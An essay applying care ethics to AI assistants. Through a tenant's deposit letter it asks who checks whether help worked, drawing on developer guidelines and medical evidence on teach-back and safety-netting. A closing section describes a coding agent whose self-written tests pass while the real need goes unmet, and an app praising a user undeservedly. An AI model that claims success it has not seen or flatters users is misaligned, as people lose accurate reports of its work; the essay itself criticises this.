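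The friend who brought the painkillers late had tried all night to reach the man, but he still went without relief. For Noddings, there is clearly a caring relation if he sees her at the door at six in the morning and understands how long she has been trying. Kittay can agree that her effort might do him good, but he can't take up relief he never had. It is less clear what Engster's standard implies. Darwall holds that a person who cares for someone ought to be guided by that person's good in what she wants and does, and the friend was. She gave good care if that is enough, but not if care must also benefit the recipient, though nobody would blame her. By Tronto's standard she clearly did not give good care, because the man needed relief during the night. That standard also calls for her to find out what he needs this morning, which may be a doctor.

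## Who must do the checking when the helper is an AI system

Unlike a friend who visits a sick man, an AI assistant usually can't see how the person it helped is doing after the conversation ends, and it isn't obvious whose job it is to find out.

Suppose a landlord keeps a former tenant's $900 deposit without explaining why. She asks an AI assistant for a letter to get it back. The assistant writes an accurate letter that gives the legal deadline for returning a deposit and asks for a list of any deductions. She types "perfect, thanks" and ends the conversation.

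The same transcript could precede any of three outcomes. The tenant may send the letter and have the money within a fortnight. She may dread the quarrel and never send it. Or she may get the money but lose the landlord's goodwill, which mattered more because she needed a reference for her next flat and he now refuses to write one. In Tronto's terms, the first outcome meets the need, the second doesn't, and the third meets it but causes a new problem.

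The tenant's "Perfect, thanks" responds only to the letter, and it may not be reliable even about that. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024), in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?*, describe research showing that people apply human manners to machines whether or not they think the machine has a mind. In studies from the 1990s, people rated a computer's work more highly when the machine was in front of them. Those studies are too old to show how much politeness inflates the thanks that people type to a chatbot, but the tenant's "perfect" could be partly courtesy, like the thanks that a woman gives a volunteer who insisted on feeding her.

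So somebody has to look beyond the transcript, and who that is depends on who is doing the caring. The carer could be the assistant itself, the developer caring for people through the assistant, or the tenant using it to take care of herself.

### The assistant as the carer

If the assistant is the carer, the fourth phase seems to be its job, since Tronto expects carers to attend to how the recipient responds. But it may not qualify as a carer under Noddings' condition. The tenant could easily meet her half by feeling that the assistant took trouble over her. The carer's half, which requires attention and a shift of motive, is harder to meet. A tired friend who puts down her own work to help with the letter clearly meets it, but the assistant had no work of its own to put down. Its motives may always be directed towards the user, or it may have no motives at all, and nobody can tell from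 the letter which is true.

The assistant may also fail Tronto's narrower test, which requires a disposition as well as an activity. Tronto thinks that aides who see their work purely as a job are unusual. The nurses' aides Timothy Diamond interviewed often complained about the pay but regarded the work as important caring. Tronto also holds that caring implies "the acceptance of some form of burden," so someone who says she cares about the world's hungry but does nothing for them doesn't understand the word. An assistant that generates a letter in a few seconds takes on little burden.

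*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point. An AI system's time and attention aren't scarce, so its help signals less than a person's would, and people may come to find it less meaningful. The paper assumes that present systems have no experiences, while noting that others dispute this. It argues that care in close human relationships means concern for the other person for her own sake. An AI system's helpfulness depends on the company behind it, so it may stop when a payment lapses or the programming changes. After an update, the companion chatbot Replika stopped returning users' sexual advances, and some users said that this had done them real harm.

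Earp and colleagues also present the opposing case, that a system that never tires, has no favourites and expects nothing back may meet some needs more consistently than a person could. It could counsel a whole community after a natural disaster without burning out. Tirelessness would be an advantage in the fourth phase, which people often skip because they are busy.

Alberts and colleagues hold that how a user feels treated by a system matters morally, whatever the system can or can't intend, so they don't think the question about minds has to come first. For example, they discuss an app that says "Well done!" to somebody who has taken no steps that day. Their view would give the tenant grounds for complaint if the assistant were rude to her, but it helps less if a courteous, accurate letter loses her a reference.

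Writers on care robots have had a similar argument about machines that lift and carry. Aimee van Wynsberghe, an ethicist who builds on Tronto, argues that care is a practice between people and can't be reduced to a set of tasks for a machine. According to *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), she concludes that anyone judging a robot must consider its effect on the relationships and responsibilities around the patient as well as its precision. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has drawn attention to what carers might lose if machines took over caring. For the tenant, the worry would be that the letter replaced a conversation with a friend or a tenants' union volunteer who would have asked her a month later how it went.

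Londoño and colleagues surveyed 298 caregivers online in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or assist with moving around. The caregivers were generally positive, especially about logistics and heavy physical work, but less so about tasks that involve a lot of personal contact. They expected robots to reduce their work and make patients more independent, but they worried about dependability and jobs, and they wanted humans to oversee the robots. The survey did not include patients, whose response Tronto would most want to hear.

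The robot that monitors vital signs does part of the fourth phase. It records how the patient's body is responding, and a nurse judges what the record means. Neither step requires deciding whether the robot cares. The tenant's assistant can't do even this much, because it has nothing to record about her once she leaves.

Some developers describe their assistants as caring. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says that their helpfulness should come from "deep and genuine care for users' overall flourishing". Anthropic also says there that it doesn't know whether Claude has any kind of consciousness, and that it uses human terms because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts. The Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* criticises this, arguing that a company creates real risks for users when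 it describes its system as akin to a person.

Earp and colleagues think a developer whose product plays the part of a friend or partner faces a risk either way. If the developer keeps reminding people that the apparent care depends on programming, they may feel let down. If it doesn't, they may believe the system is on their side and tell it things they would otherwise keep private. A tenant who believed the assistant cared about her might also assume that somebody was following her case when nobody was.

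Even an assistant that passed every test for caring could not find out what the landlord did unless the tenant had given it access to something such as her email. Similarly, a doctor who covers one night shift won't see her patients again, but she still cares for them properly if she leaves notes for someone who will. If the assistant is a carer of this kind, it has done its duty only when somebody else is there to take over.

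### The developer as the carer

If the assistant is an instrument of its developer's care, like a van that delivers hot meals, the developer must do the checking. The developer noticed that people need help with letters, took some responsibility by building a product, and now gives the help through it. Tronto says that marketing a new product isn't care, but she allows that an activity can have a caring aim alongside another aim. A company that wants subscriptions and also wants tenants to get their deposits back might fit her definition.

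Earp and colleagues call a user's relationship with an AI system "layered", because a provider stands behind the system and shapes what passes between it and the user. They compare this with parents who hire a nanny, in what is mainly a transaction, to have a mainly caring relationship with their child. But the parents are concerned about the child for her own sake, and if they had to let the nanny go, they would try to prepare the child for it. On this account, a provider has no such built-in concern for its users, and it has an interest in keeping them on the product.

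Parents who hire a nanny also check on the child. They come home, look at her and ask about her day, and if she is miserable they talk to the nanny. A developer that claims to care for the tenant through its assistant has taken on the parents' role, but it never sees how she is afterward.

Tronto remarks that in bureaucracies, the people who make the decisions seldom see the care itself. The same applies to AI developers, since the staff who decided how an assistant should write about deposits will probably never meet a tenant who used it. In one way they are further from the outcome than the manager of a meals agency, whose volunteer sees the untouched plate and could tell her about it if she asked. No volunteer sees what happens to the tenant, and the closest thing the developer has to a report is a transcript that ends in "perfect, thanks".

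One result of dividing care up like this is what Tronto calls "privileged irresponsibility", in which relatively privileged people can ignore hardships they don't face themselves. People have to notice a problem before they can take responsibility for it, so their ignorance protects them. Tronto imagines someone from the upper middle class who says, "I pay my maid the going rate." That person doesn't have to think about whether the maid can support her own household on that wage, or who looks after the maid's children while she looks after someone else's. Tronto says the problem persists without anyone deliberately refusing to take responsibility.

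The same thing could happen at a developer. Its engineers might confirm that the letters are accurate, and its managers might see that most users come back. They would miss the tenant who never sent her letter, without anyone having decided to ignore her. She would count as a success in both checks, because her letter was accurate and she might well return for help with something else.

The term doesn't fit developers perfectly. Tronto applied it mainly to people whose comfort depends on others doing the caring, and to white people who benefit from racism without thinking themselves prejudiced. A developer doesn't live off the tenant's labour in that way. Part of the developer's ignorance also protects the tenant, who might reasonably object to a company following her dispute with her landlord. But respect for her privacy explains only why the company doesn't watch her. It could still ask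 tenants who were willing to talk what became of their letters.

A second company often stands between the model's developer and the user. Anthropic calls the businesses and individuals who build on its models "operators". It says that operators often aren't monitoring conversations in real time, and that by accepting its usage policies they take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. If the tenant used an advice app that runs on another company's model, the model's developer could regard her as the app's customer, while the app's owner could regard the letter as the model's work. Kim and colleagues complain that on social media, similarly, everyone sees the same problem but nobody is positioned to act on it.

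Of the two companies, the app's owner can usually check more easily. It knows that its users have trouble with landlords, and it may have a way to write to them. The model's developer also serves programmers and novelists, and would have to find the conversations about deposits among millions of others before it could ask anyone about them.

### What the developers have published

Anthropic asks Claude to look beyond the literal request to the user's immediate desires, her final goals, the unstated standards an answer should meet, her right to make decisions about her own life, and her wellbeing, including her "long-term flourishing". For the tenant, the immediate desire was a letter and the final goal was $900. Her wellbeing also included finding somewhere to live, for which she needed the reference. The list is useful because it separates needs that she did not distinguish when she replied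 "perfect, thanks".

The company doesn't want Claude to be paternalistic about this. It says Claude should avoid encouraging reliance that isn't in a person's interest, and that acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". This comes close to Engster's standard, which combines the recipient's good with respect for her wishes, and the appeal to endorsement also recalls Kittay. But the tenant endorsed the letter a few seconds after reading it, and would reflect on it only later, perhaps when a letting agent asked for her previous landlord's name.

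Anthropic also wants people to leave their conversations "feeling better off". This is a weak test of care, because the tenant who never sends the letter may still leave feeling better off. The company adds that people should generally feel that Claude has had a positive impact on their lives. This is a better test, but only the tenant can apply it, and only after some time.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude typically can't check what people say about themselves or their intentions. It therefore considers Claude's behavior reasonable if Claude does the best it can on a sensible interpretation of the available information, even if that information later proves false. This standard judges the assistant's conduct rather than the result, much as Steyl's "good care" does. Anthropic also says that people who give false context to obtain help take on at least part of the responsibility for any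 harm. That passage is mainly about people who lie to get dangerous information. The tenant didn't lie but failed to mention the reference, probably because she didn't see that it mattered. The principle may therefore excuse the assistant, but it doesn't make the loss her fault.

An assistant that starts each conversation afresh also can't connect the tenant who returns in June, upset about a reference, with the letter from April. An assistant that keeps notes could, but only if she comes back and mentions the reference.

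Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message, since its way of answering works more like a policy than an individual choice. The exercise is useful for deposit letters. If three hundred of the thousand tenants would never send theirs, a line about how to send it might help more than a better second paragraph. But to do the exercise well, somebody has to know whether the number is three hundred or three, and the assistant can't learn that by imagining the tenants.

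Anthropic implies that it is better placed than Claude to know how Claude's help turns out. It says Claude should generally follow its more specific guidelines because the company can see patterns across many interactions and "the practical consequences of different approaches", which individual conversations may not reveal. If that is right, much of Tronto's fourth phase, care-receiving, belongs to the developer by its own account. The passage doesn't explain how the company learns about the consequences, and this matters because even a million transcripts show only what people typed before they left.

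Since 2024, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published the Model Spec, an account of how its models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company says that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, and to be able to identify and question problems of fairness. This partly answers Tronto's complaint that care recipients can't take their grievances to the people who arranged the care. However, a tenant who has lost a reference would first have to suspect that the letter was to blame.

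*Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports that OpenAI has also begun gathering challenging prompts to test how well its models follow each principle in the Model Spec. In Tronto's terms, such a test measures competence in care-giving. It can show whether a model writes a good letter, but not whether good letters get deposits back, because no landlord receives the letters written in the test.

Human review has the same limit. Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, a French news report from October 2026, describes Anthropic's rules for businesses that use Claude to make recommendations affecting a person's health or finances. A qualified human must be able to review the recommendation, and the person must know that an AI was involved. A reviewer might well catch a wrong deadline in the tenant's letter, or think to ask about the reference. Unless he hears from her afterwards,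 he won't know about the drafts folder.

All these are statements of what the companies intend. Anthropic itself warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals.

### The tenant as her own carer

It is also possible that the tenant was her own only caregiver. She noticed the problem, decided what to do about it, and used an assistant to write the letter, as she might once have copied one from a book. On this reading she is also responsible for the fourth phase, and she is well placed for it because she will see whether the money arrives and hear what the landlord says about the reference.

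Looking after one's own affairs seems to count as care on Tronto's account, even though she says that care reaches out to something other than the self and is "neither self-referring nor self-absorbing". Her definition includes our own bodies and selves in the world that we maintain and repair, and she writes of care-givers whose need to care for themselves conflicts with what they must do for others.

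Tronto's point that money meets no need until somebody uses it supports this reading, because the same is true of a letter. The tenant does most of the work of getting the deposit back, since she has to sign the letter, send it, and hold her ground when the landlord rings. A developer that counted each finished letter as a tenant helped would overlook that work.

The tool reading is convenient for developers, which is a reason to be careful with it. A book of sample letters doesn't respond to the reader's situation, but the assistant wrote a firm letter for this tenant when a gentler one might have saved both the deposit and the reference. She had asked for help because she didn't know how such letters work, so she couldn't easily judge that herself. Tronto also observes that people who think of themselves as independent adults find it hard to recognise that they are needy too. The tool reading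 suits a tenant who needed only the wording, but it serves the one with the unsent draft badly, because she lacked the nerve to start an argument.

Toolmakers have duties too. A ladder company doesn't need to call each customer to ask whether she reached the gutter, but it should know if the rungs break. If tenants regularly lose their references after using letters an assistant wrote, the developer should want to know, even if it considers the assistant only a tool.

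How much of the checking falls to the tenant depends partly on how she gets the assistant. Earp and colleagues describe a range, from commercial services that the provider controls almost completely to models that people run and adjust on their own computers. If she ran the model on her own laptop, no company would see the conversation, so she could hardly expect one to follow up. A commercial provider can change how the assistant writes such letters for everyone at once, which is a good reason to give the provider some of the checking.

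The tenant finds out what happened to her deposit, but she sent only one letter and can't tell whether a different one would have worked better. The provider could compare thousands of letters if it knew which ones worked. She has no obligation to report back to a company whose product she used for five minutes, so the provider will have to ask her.

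## What can be checked before the conversation ends

The tenant who never sends her letter already dreaded the quarrel when she opened the assistant, and the tenant who loses her reference already needed it. Neither could have told the assistant what the landlord would do, but each could have mentioned her worry or her need during the conversation if prompted.

A procedure for prompting her might go like this:

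1. State the need as understood, and let her correct it. "You want your $900 back, and you don't need anything else from this landlord, such as a reference. Tell me if that's wrong."
2. Help her, which here means writing the letter.
3. Ask for something that shows how she will use it. "When do you think you'll send it, and what will you say if he rings you?"
4. Read her reply for what it shows about the need, leaving any thanks aside.
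5. Change the letter or the plan if the reply calls for it.
6. Tell her what to expect, what would show that the letter hasn't worked, and what to do then.

Clinicians already do much of this with patients, so most of the evidence comes from medicine. Every step also takes time or effort from the tenant, who only came for a letter.

### Stating the need

The assistant can ask the tenant a question before it writes the letter, or it can write the letter and state what it has assumed. Asking gets an answer but delays the letter. Stating an assumption avoids the delay, but she may skim past it if it is wrong. The choice should depend on how much the answer would change the letter and how hard a mistake would be to undo. The assistant should ask about the reference because she can't unsend a firm letter, but it can choose between "Dear" and "Hello" without asking.

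Questions also have a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), Zheng, Zheng and colleagues had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or renting an apartment in Chicago. Half got an answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences and got an answer that reflected their replies. The researchers had prepared the answers in advance, and two of the three that each person saw broke a requirement in the written brief. In one scenario, someone needs a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asks whether they would rather install it themselves, then recommends a self-install lock that takes two weeks to arrive.

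The people who answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied than the other group, and few of them thought the questions took much effort. They also spent less time reading the answer, an average of 55 seconds compared with 81, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They accepted 60% of the answers with a fault on a point the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere.

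Some of the extra acceptance was justified, because the people who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct answers. Participants also didn't have to live with the earbuds, and people may read more carefully when they have to live with the result. The experiment also can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting an answer that fits. Still, it suggests that something similar could happen to the tenant. If the assistant asks whether she wants a firm or a friendly letter and then writes the friendly one she chose, she may feel that the letter has been dealt with and miss a wrong deadline in it.

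Zheng and colleagues suggest that a system should check its work most carefully on the points it has asked about, which would take no effort from the user. They also suggest following the answer with a question that prompts the user to revisit her requirements. They tested neither idea, but both seem sensible. So the assistant should ask about the reference, but shouldn't take her answer as a sign that the letter is right.

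### When a correct answer doesn't get across

Suppose the assistant has understood the need and writes an accurate letter. The tenant may still not get the benefit of it.

In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) measured how much gets lost at this point. They took 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral judgement from a standard test of language models, and asked GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8b each one fifty times. They then recruited 650 people, who answered some questions alone and others with a model's help. Participants could talk to the model however they liked, and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

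In mathematics, people using GPT-4o did better than people working alone, but worse than GPT-4o by itself. Across all subjects, GPT-4o alone beat the smaller model by 25 percentage points, but people using GPT-4o beat people using the smaller model by only 5 to 9 points. Much of the better model's advantage was therefore missing from people's answers.

The researchers examined more than 300 conversations in which the person answered incorrectly, even though GPT-4o always answered the same question correctly by itself. In 36% of these, the model gave the correct answer but the person submitted a different one. In the rest, the model gave a wrong or unclear answer, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out information needed to solve the problem.

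These failures need different remedies. The tenant left out the fact about her reference, and stating the need back to her gives her a chance to supply it. But if a person doesn't use a correct answer, nothing in the answer will show this. The tenant's letter might correctly give the date by which the landlord must return the money, and she might mistake it for her own deadline for writing to him. The assistant could discover the mistake only from something she says afterwards.

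Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle incomplete questions better. The participants were answering questions set by someone else, and the percentages are approximate because the researchers used GPT-4o to classify the conversations. People who tried a question alone and then again with a model corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones, so the study does not show that help is useless.

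The assistant also has to choose how many versions of the letter to give the tenant. Offering three would respect her right to decide, but she isn't well placed to judge between them. One letter is easier to use. If she has mentioned the reference, it might be a short, friendly one that asks for the money and leaves the law for a second letter, though the landlord may find it easier to ignore.

### Asking for use, not approval

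Helpers usually finish by asking "Does that help?" or "Does that make sense?" The tenant will say yes, much as she would tell a waiter that the food was fine, because it is an easy and polite way to end the conversation.

Helpers tend to overrate how well they have been understood. The systematic review *Teach-back* cites a study in which 77% of doctors believed their patients knew their diagnosis, but only 57% of the patients could recall it correctly. In another study it cites, 75% of surgeons thought they communicated well with their patients, but only 21% of their patients reported satisfactory communication.

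In teach-back, the clinician checks whether a patient has understood something new by explaining it, asking the patient to say it in their own words, correcting any mistakes, and asking again. According to *Nurse Practitioners' Use of Communication Techniques*, the clinician asks how the patient would follow the instructions at home and makes it plain that being clear is the clinician's job. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* recommends opening with a "framing statement", which puts the focus on how well they are communicating and may spare the patient some embarrassment.

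An assistant could ask the mother who wanted to know how to treat her son's burned hand: "I've given you a lot of steps at a bad moment. What are you going to do first, and what are you going to keep off it?" If she says that she'll cool it and then put butter on it, the assistant has learned of a mistake that "thanks, that's clear" would have hidden.

Most of the studies concern people who have to follow medical instructions at home. For *Closing the loop* (2003), Dean Schillinger and his colleagues taped visits at a public hospital between 38 physicians and 74 patients with diabetes who had difficulty understanding health information. The physicians checked what a patient had remembered or understood in only 12 of 61 visits, and for 15 of the 124 new ideas they introduced.

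Patients whose physicians did check were more likely to have better blood sugar control than the group average. After adjustment for other factors, the odds were about 15 times higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2 to 111. Physicians checked in so few visits that the study can't establish how large the difference is. It also can't show that checking caused the difference. Physicians who check may be better in other ways too, and some may check mainly with patients they expect to answer well. UCSF's announcement of the study, *Simple Communication Technique Could Help Diabetes Patients* (2003), quotes Schillinger as saying that the visits didn't need to be longer, which removes one common excuse for not checking.

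Randomised trials are better evidence, and *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026) covers nine, with 1,299 participants. The clearest benefit was in giving children the right dose of medicine. In one trial, 5.4% of caregivers taught with teach-back made mistakes with a daily liquid medicine, against 47.8% of those who had ordinary counselling. In another, researchers measured the doses caregivers gave at home, and 30.4% of the teach-back group made some error, against 54.2% of the others. Şenol and colleagues rate the evidence on dosing as of moderate certainty, and the evidence on asthma, diabetes, tooth care and parents' confidence as low or very low.

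However, most of these trials tested teach-back combined with other methods. The caregivers who made fewer dosing errors had also received a demonstration of the dose and instructions in pictures or plain language, and any of these might have accounted for most of the improvement. One trial isolated the effect of teach-back by adding it to pictures that showed how much toothpaste to put on a child's brush. Caregivers who received teach-back came slightly closer to the right amount, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. In the diabetes trial, teach-back did no better than a multimedia lesson.

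The findings for adults are mixed as well. Şenol and colleagues describe a recent meta-analysis that found no consistent effect on knowledge, but some improvement in confidence and adherence to healthy behaviour. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease*, a scoping review, reports more favourable results for knowledge and self-care, but less certain evidence that patients return to hospital less often.

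A check of this kind probably helps when someone has to carry out exact steps at home, though nobody knows how much of the help comes from the check itself. The case for an AI assistant using one is strongest for the burn or a dose of medicine, and weaker for a letter. A parent typing on a phone may also give a shorter, vaguer answer than she would in a clinic with a syringe in her hand.

People also resent being tested. A tenant who has already fought three landlords might find it patronising to be asked to explain her own letter. The question in the list above avoids some of this by asking about her plans, which she knows better than the assistant does, instead of quizzing her on the law, but it can still feel nosy. A person who wants the capital of Peru doesn't need to say what she'll do with it, and a good assistant would save the question for cases where she has to act on the answer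 and a mistake would harm her.

Yet leaving it to people to speak up doesn't work very well either. After their experiment, Zheng and colleagues showed participants each planted fault and asked whether they had noticed it. When people said they had only suspected something was wrong, they had accepted the faulty paragraph 90% of the time, and hardly any had named the fault. Some of them may have invented the suspicion afterwards. A tenant who vaguely feels that the letter is too harsh will probably type "perfect, thanks" too.

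### Reading the reply

Suppose the assistant asks when she'll send the letter and what she'll say if the landlord rings.

She may write, "Tonight, by email. If he rings I'll ask him to put it in writing." She understands the letter and has thought about the awkward part, so the assistant should not ask another question, which would only give her more to do that evening.

She may write, "Not sure, I suppose at some point. He shouts." The obstacle is then the phone call, and a better second paragraph won't remove it. The assistant could offer a two-line email asking him to reply only in writing, or suggest that someone from a tenants' union send the letter for her. She may also decide that $900 isn't worth being shouted at. That is up to her, and the assistant shouldn't keep raising the subject.

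If she writes, "Will he be annoyed? I've put him down as a reference," the letter has to change. She mentioned the reference because the question made her picture the landlord reading the letter. She might have missed the earlier line about references, because it required her to check a sentence, which people do badly.

She may also write "thanks!!" or nothing at all. Clinicians who use teach-back can repeat the cycle until the patient has understood, but someone using an assistant can leave at any moment. The assistant should therefore put the letter before the question, so that she loses nothing by ignoring the question, and should ask only once. It shouldn't take silence as a yes. Since she may not reply, anything she must know for her own protection has to be in the answer already.

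Even the best reply, "Tonight, by email," shows only that she understands the letter and means to send it, not that she will. She may have typed it partly because it seemed to be the expected answer. But even if she made up the plan to be polite, she had to think of one, and she wouldn't need to do that to reply "yes, very helpful."

### Preparing the person for what comes after

Most visits to a family doctor end without a definite diagnosis, according to *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022). In 1987 the British doctor Roger Neighbour gave the name safety-netting to a habit that deals with this. When a doctor settles on a provisional diagnosis, he asks himself what he expects to happen if he is right, how he will know if he is wrong, and what he would do then.

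The questions suit an assistant because it, too, has to let people go before it knows how things will turn out. For the tenant, it might answer: "He should return the money or send you a list of deductions by the date in the letter. If he does neither, or offers you part of it to drop the matter, I'd show this letter to a tenants' union before replying. If he brings up the reference, I'd wait until the next day to answer him."

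Friedemann Smith and colleagues carried out a realist review of 95 documents from ten countries, with most from Britain, to study how and for whom safety-netting works as well as whether it does. Studies found safety-netting in 65% of consultations in England and 90% in Scotland, but many patients don't recognise it as a regular part of a visit, don't understand what the doctor means, or feel dismissed by it. A patient who hears only "come back if it doesn't get better" may conclude that the doctor thinks she is wasting his time. In one study of late cancer diagnoses, patients had felt dismissed at earlier visits where the doctor hadn't explained what else the symptom could be or what to do if it persisted.

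The review also describes what makes the advice easier to act on. It should address the particular patient's worries, include the reasons behind it, and cover what to look out for and by when, in words the patient can follow and remember. It should also come with something the patient can look at again later. Showing people a sign works better than describing it. Patients who don't like to bother the doctor do better with a follow-up visit the doctor has already arranged.

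By these standards, an assistant's usual closing line, "consider consulting a legal professional", is poor safety-netting. It applies equally to every tenant, gives no date and leaves out what would make a lawyer necessary. It may also sound like a way of ending the conversation. The assistant has an advantage over a doctor because its advice is already in writing and she can find it again. But the doctor's patient can return to a surgery that keeps her records, while an assistant that starts afresh each time won't remember the letter. "Come back if he refuses" is more useful with a reminder to paste in the letter and his reply.

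It is uncertain whether safety-netting makes patients safer. Of the 64 research articles in the review, 36 were qualitative studies and only two were randomised trials. According to *Development of a tool for coding safety-netting behaviours in primary care*, better trials may never be run, because safety-netting is now so common that sending some patients home without it could seem unethical. The recommendations therefore rest mostly on patients' and doctors' accounts of good and bad experiences, and on the common sense of telling people when to worry.

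A nervous tenant will probably use at most one or two warning signs of retaliation, each with something she can do about it. A list of six ways the landlord might retaliate would be thorough, but it could easily persuade her not to send the letter.

A Swedish project described in *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care* combined the two techniques. Eighteen clinicians, seven patients and one carer developed strategies together, including asking a teach-back question about the safety-netting advice and making it easier for the patient to return. An assistant could similarly ask the tenant, "What would make you think this isn't working?" If she can't answer, she hasn't taken in the advice. But this would be a second question, so when the danger lies mainly in what happens later, as with the burn, it is probably better to ask it instead of the question about sending the letter.

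### Whether this fulfils the fourth phase

Neighbour's questions were for doctors to ask themselves, including how they would know if they were wrong. According to *The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)*, later work turned these questions into advice for patients, such as when to expect their symptoms to improve. *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations* defines this advice as information that helps a patient or carer recognise when to seek more help, which means the patient now has to notice if the doctor was wrong.

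Something similar happens when the assistant explains to the tenant how to tell if her letter has failed. Tronto doesn't require the carer to do the observing and judging, so the tenant can carry out the care-receiving phase herself. A date and two warning signs give her the kind of information Tronto wants recipients to have. Without them, she might wait four months, not knowing that the landlord had missed his deadline weeks earlier.

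The objection to giving users a list of warning signs is that it is convenient for the developer, who can regard care-receiving, Tronto's fourth phase, as finished without ever learning whether the help worked. It also leaves the checking to the person who asked for help, and the people who find that hardest are often those who needed the help most. A tenant who is too frightened to send a letter may also be too frightened to act on a warning sign.

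The disagreement becomes easier to settle if we separate judging the outcome from responding to it. The tenant can judge whether the letter worked, at least once someone has told her what to look for and she has understood. But if she finds that it didn't, someone has to be there to respond. A doctor who tells a patient to return on Friday if her fever hasn't gone relies on her to check it, but he will still see her on Friday.

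Even in medicine, that second half often goes wrong. *The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)* cites a study of 3,298 UK patients whose cancer was diagnosed as an emergency. In the preceding weeks and months, 41% of them had seen a family doctor at least three times. The study shows that patients can come back repeatedly without anyone recognising what their return means. It doesn't show that the doctors were careless, since early cancer can look like many other things.

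Telling the tenant how to judge the letter delegates part of care-receiving to her, which is fine if she understands the signs and has somewhere to take bad news. If she can phone a tenants' union, the assistant has done about as well as a night doctor who writes a good referral. If she can only return to the same assistant, which won't remember her, she still has to do most of the work. Either way, the developer can learn how the letter turned out only after the conversation has ended.

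### An agent whose tests pass

Some AI systems can check their work without waiting for a person's reply. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the errors and corrects them until its tests pass. It can seem to perform Tronto's fourth phase, care-receiving, by itself several times a minute.

Suppose a volunteer at a tenants' union asks a coding agent for a program that emails members when a landlord has missed the deadline for returning a deposit. The agent writes the program and a dozen tests, and after a few corrections all the tests pass. This gives the agent immediate evidence that the program calculates the dates correctly and sends the email.

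But the volunteer wanted members to stop losing their deposits. If most of them never open the union's emails, or the addresses on file are for flats they have just left, the tests will still pass but many members won't get their money back. The agent has seen how the program responds, but not whether the members' need has been met.

An agent's tests can also repeat its misunderstanding. If the volunteer meant working days and the agent took her to mean calendar days, it will probably write both the program and the tests in calendar days, and the tests will pass despite the mistake. The same can happen in Tronto's phases when whoever noticed the need got it wrong. Tests supplied by the volunteer would be better, as would a single real case whose deadline she already knows.

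A developer who can't see what happens to users can have another model play the user, but this is a rough guide at best. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a question and told it to behave like a person who needed the answer. The simulated users did much better than real ones because they didn't make human mistakes. Training the simulator on real conversations raised the correlation between its accuracy on each question and real people's from about 0.4 to about 0.64.

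The agent should therefore report what it has seen and what it hasn't. "The program passes its tests, but I haven't seen a message reach a real member. You could send one to yourself first, and next month count how many members replied" would be honest and would give the volunteer a way to judge the result. The agent would be guessing if it said the deposit problem was solved.

An agent that can test its own work should also ask people fewer questions. It can check the tenant's letter against everything she has told it and look up the legal deadline itself. Zheng and colleagues planted the kind of fault that a careful system could find by rereading the brief. The tenant will probably put up with only one question, and it should be the one about the reference, because she can still send a letter next week if she loses her nerve tonight, but she can't take back one that has already annoyed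 the landlord.

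## What can be learned after the conversation ends

Once the tenant closes the chat, the assistant is much like a paramedic who has left a patient at the hospital. If the paramedic mistook a heart attack for indigestion, she may never find out, and she may make the same mistake again.

### Helpers who don't hear back

*Exploring paramedic perceptions of feedback using a phenomenological approach* reports that paramedics rarely get feedback on whether their diagnoses were right or what their decisions led to. Many would like to know, and mostly have to find out informally. Emergency clinicians often don't know how their actions affected a patient's health either, according to *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians*, which describes LOOP, a system that tells them what later happened to their patients.

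In a German survey of ambulance staff, *The urgent need for patients’ diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 47% said they often or very often wondered what the hospital's final diagnosis had been, and 95% said they would use an official way to find out. The 95% figure may be too high, because people who fill in a web survey about feedback probably want it more than colleagues who ignore the invitation.

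There is some evidence that feedback helps people judge their own work. *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* reports a study in which 125 Dutch interns diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. Some interns got no feedback, some learned whether they were right, and some also learned why. All then diagnosed ten more X-rays without feedback. On those ten, confidence accounted for only 5% of the variation in accuracy among interns who had received no feedback, 12% among those who had learned whether they were right, and 19% among those who had also learned why. Even 19% is low, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the interns had become better at estimating their own confidence.

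An intern who misreads an X-ray can remember it next time, but an assistant doesn't usually change as a result of one conversation. A lesson from the tenant's letter has to reach the developer, who can change how the assistant writes the next one. News of what happened to this tenant can help her if it reaches someone who can act on it in time. To help later tenants, the developer needs to know how often letters like hers fail, which it could learn without hearing from her.

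### Telephone calls after a hospital visit

Some hospitals ring patients a day or two after they go home. Du, Anada and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, studied such calls at twelve hospitals in British Columbia, with 7,091 patients at high risk of returning to hospital. Each morning, a research assistant randomly chose up to 70 of them to be called, depending on how many nurses were free, and the rest got the usual care. A nurse rang about 48 hours after the patient left hospital, asked the patient to explain the discharge plan, went through medicines and appointments, and sorted out any problems she could.

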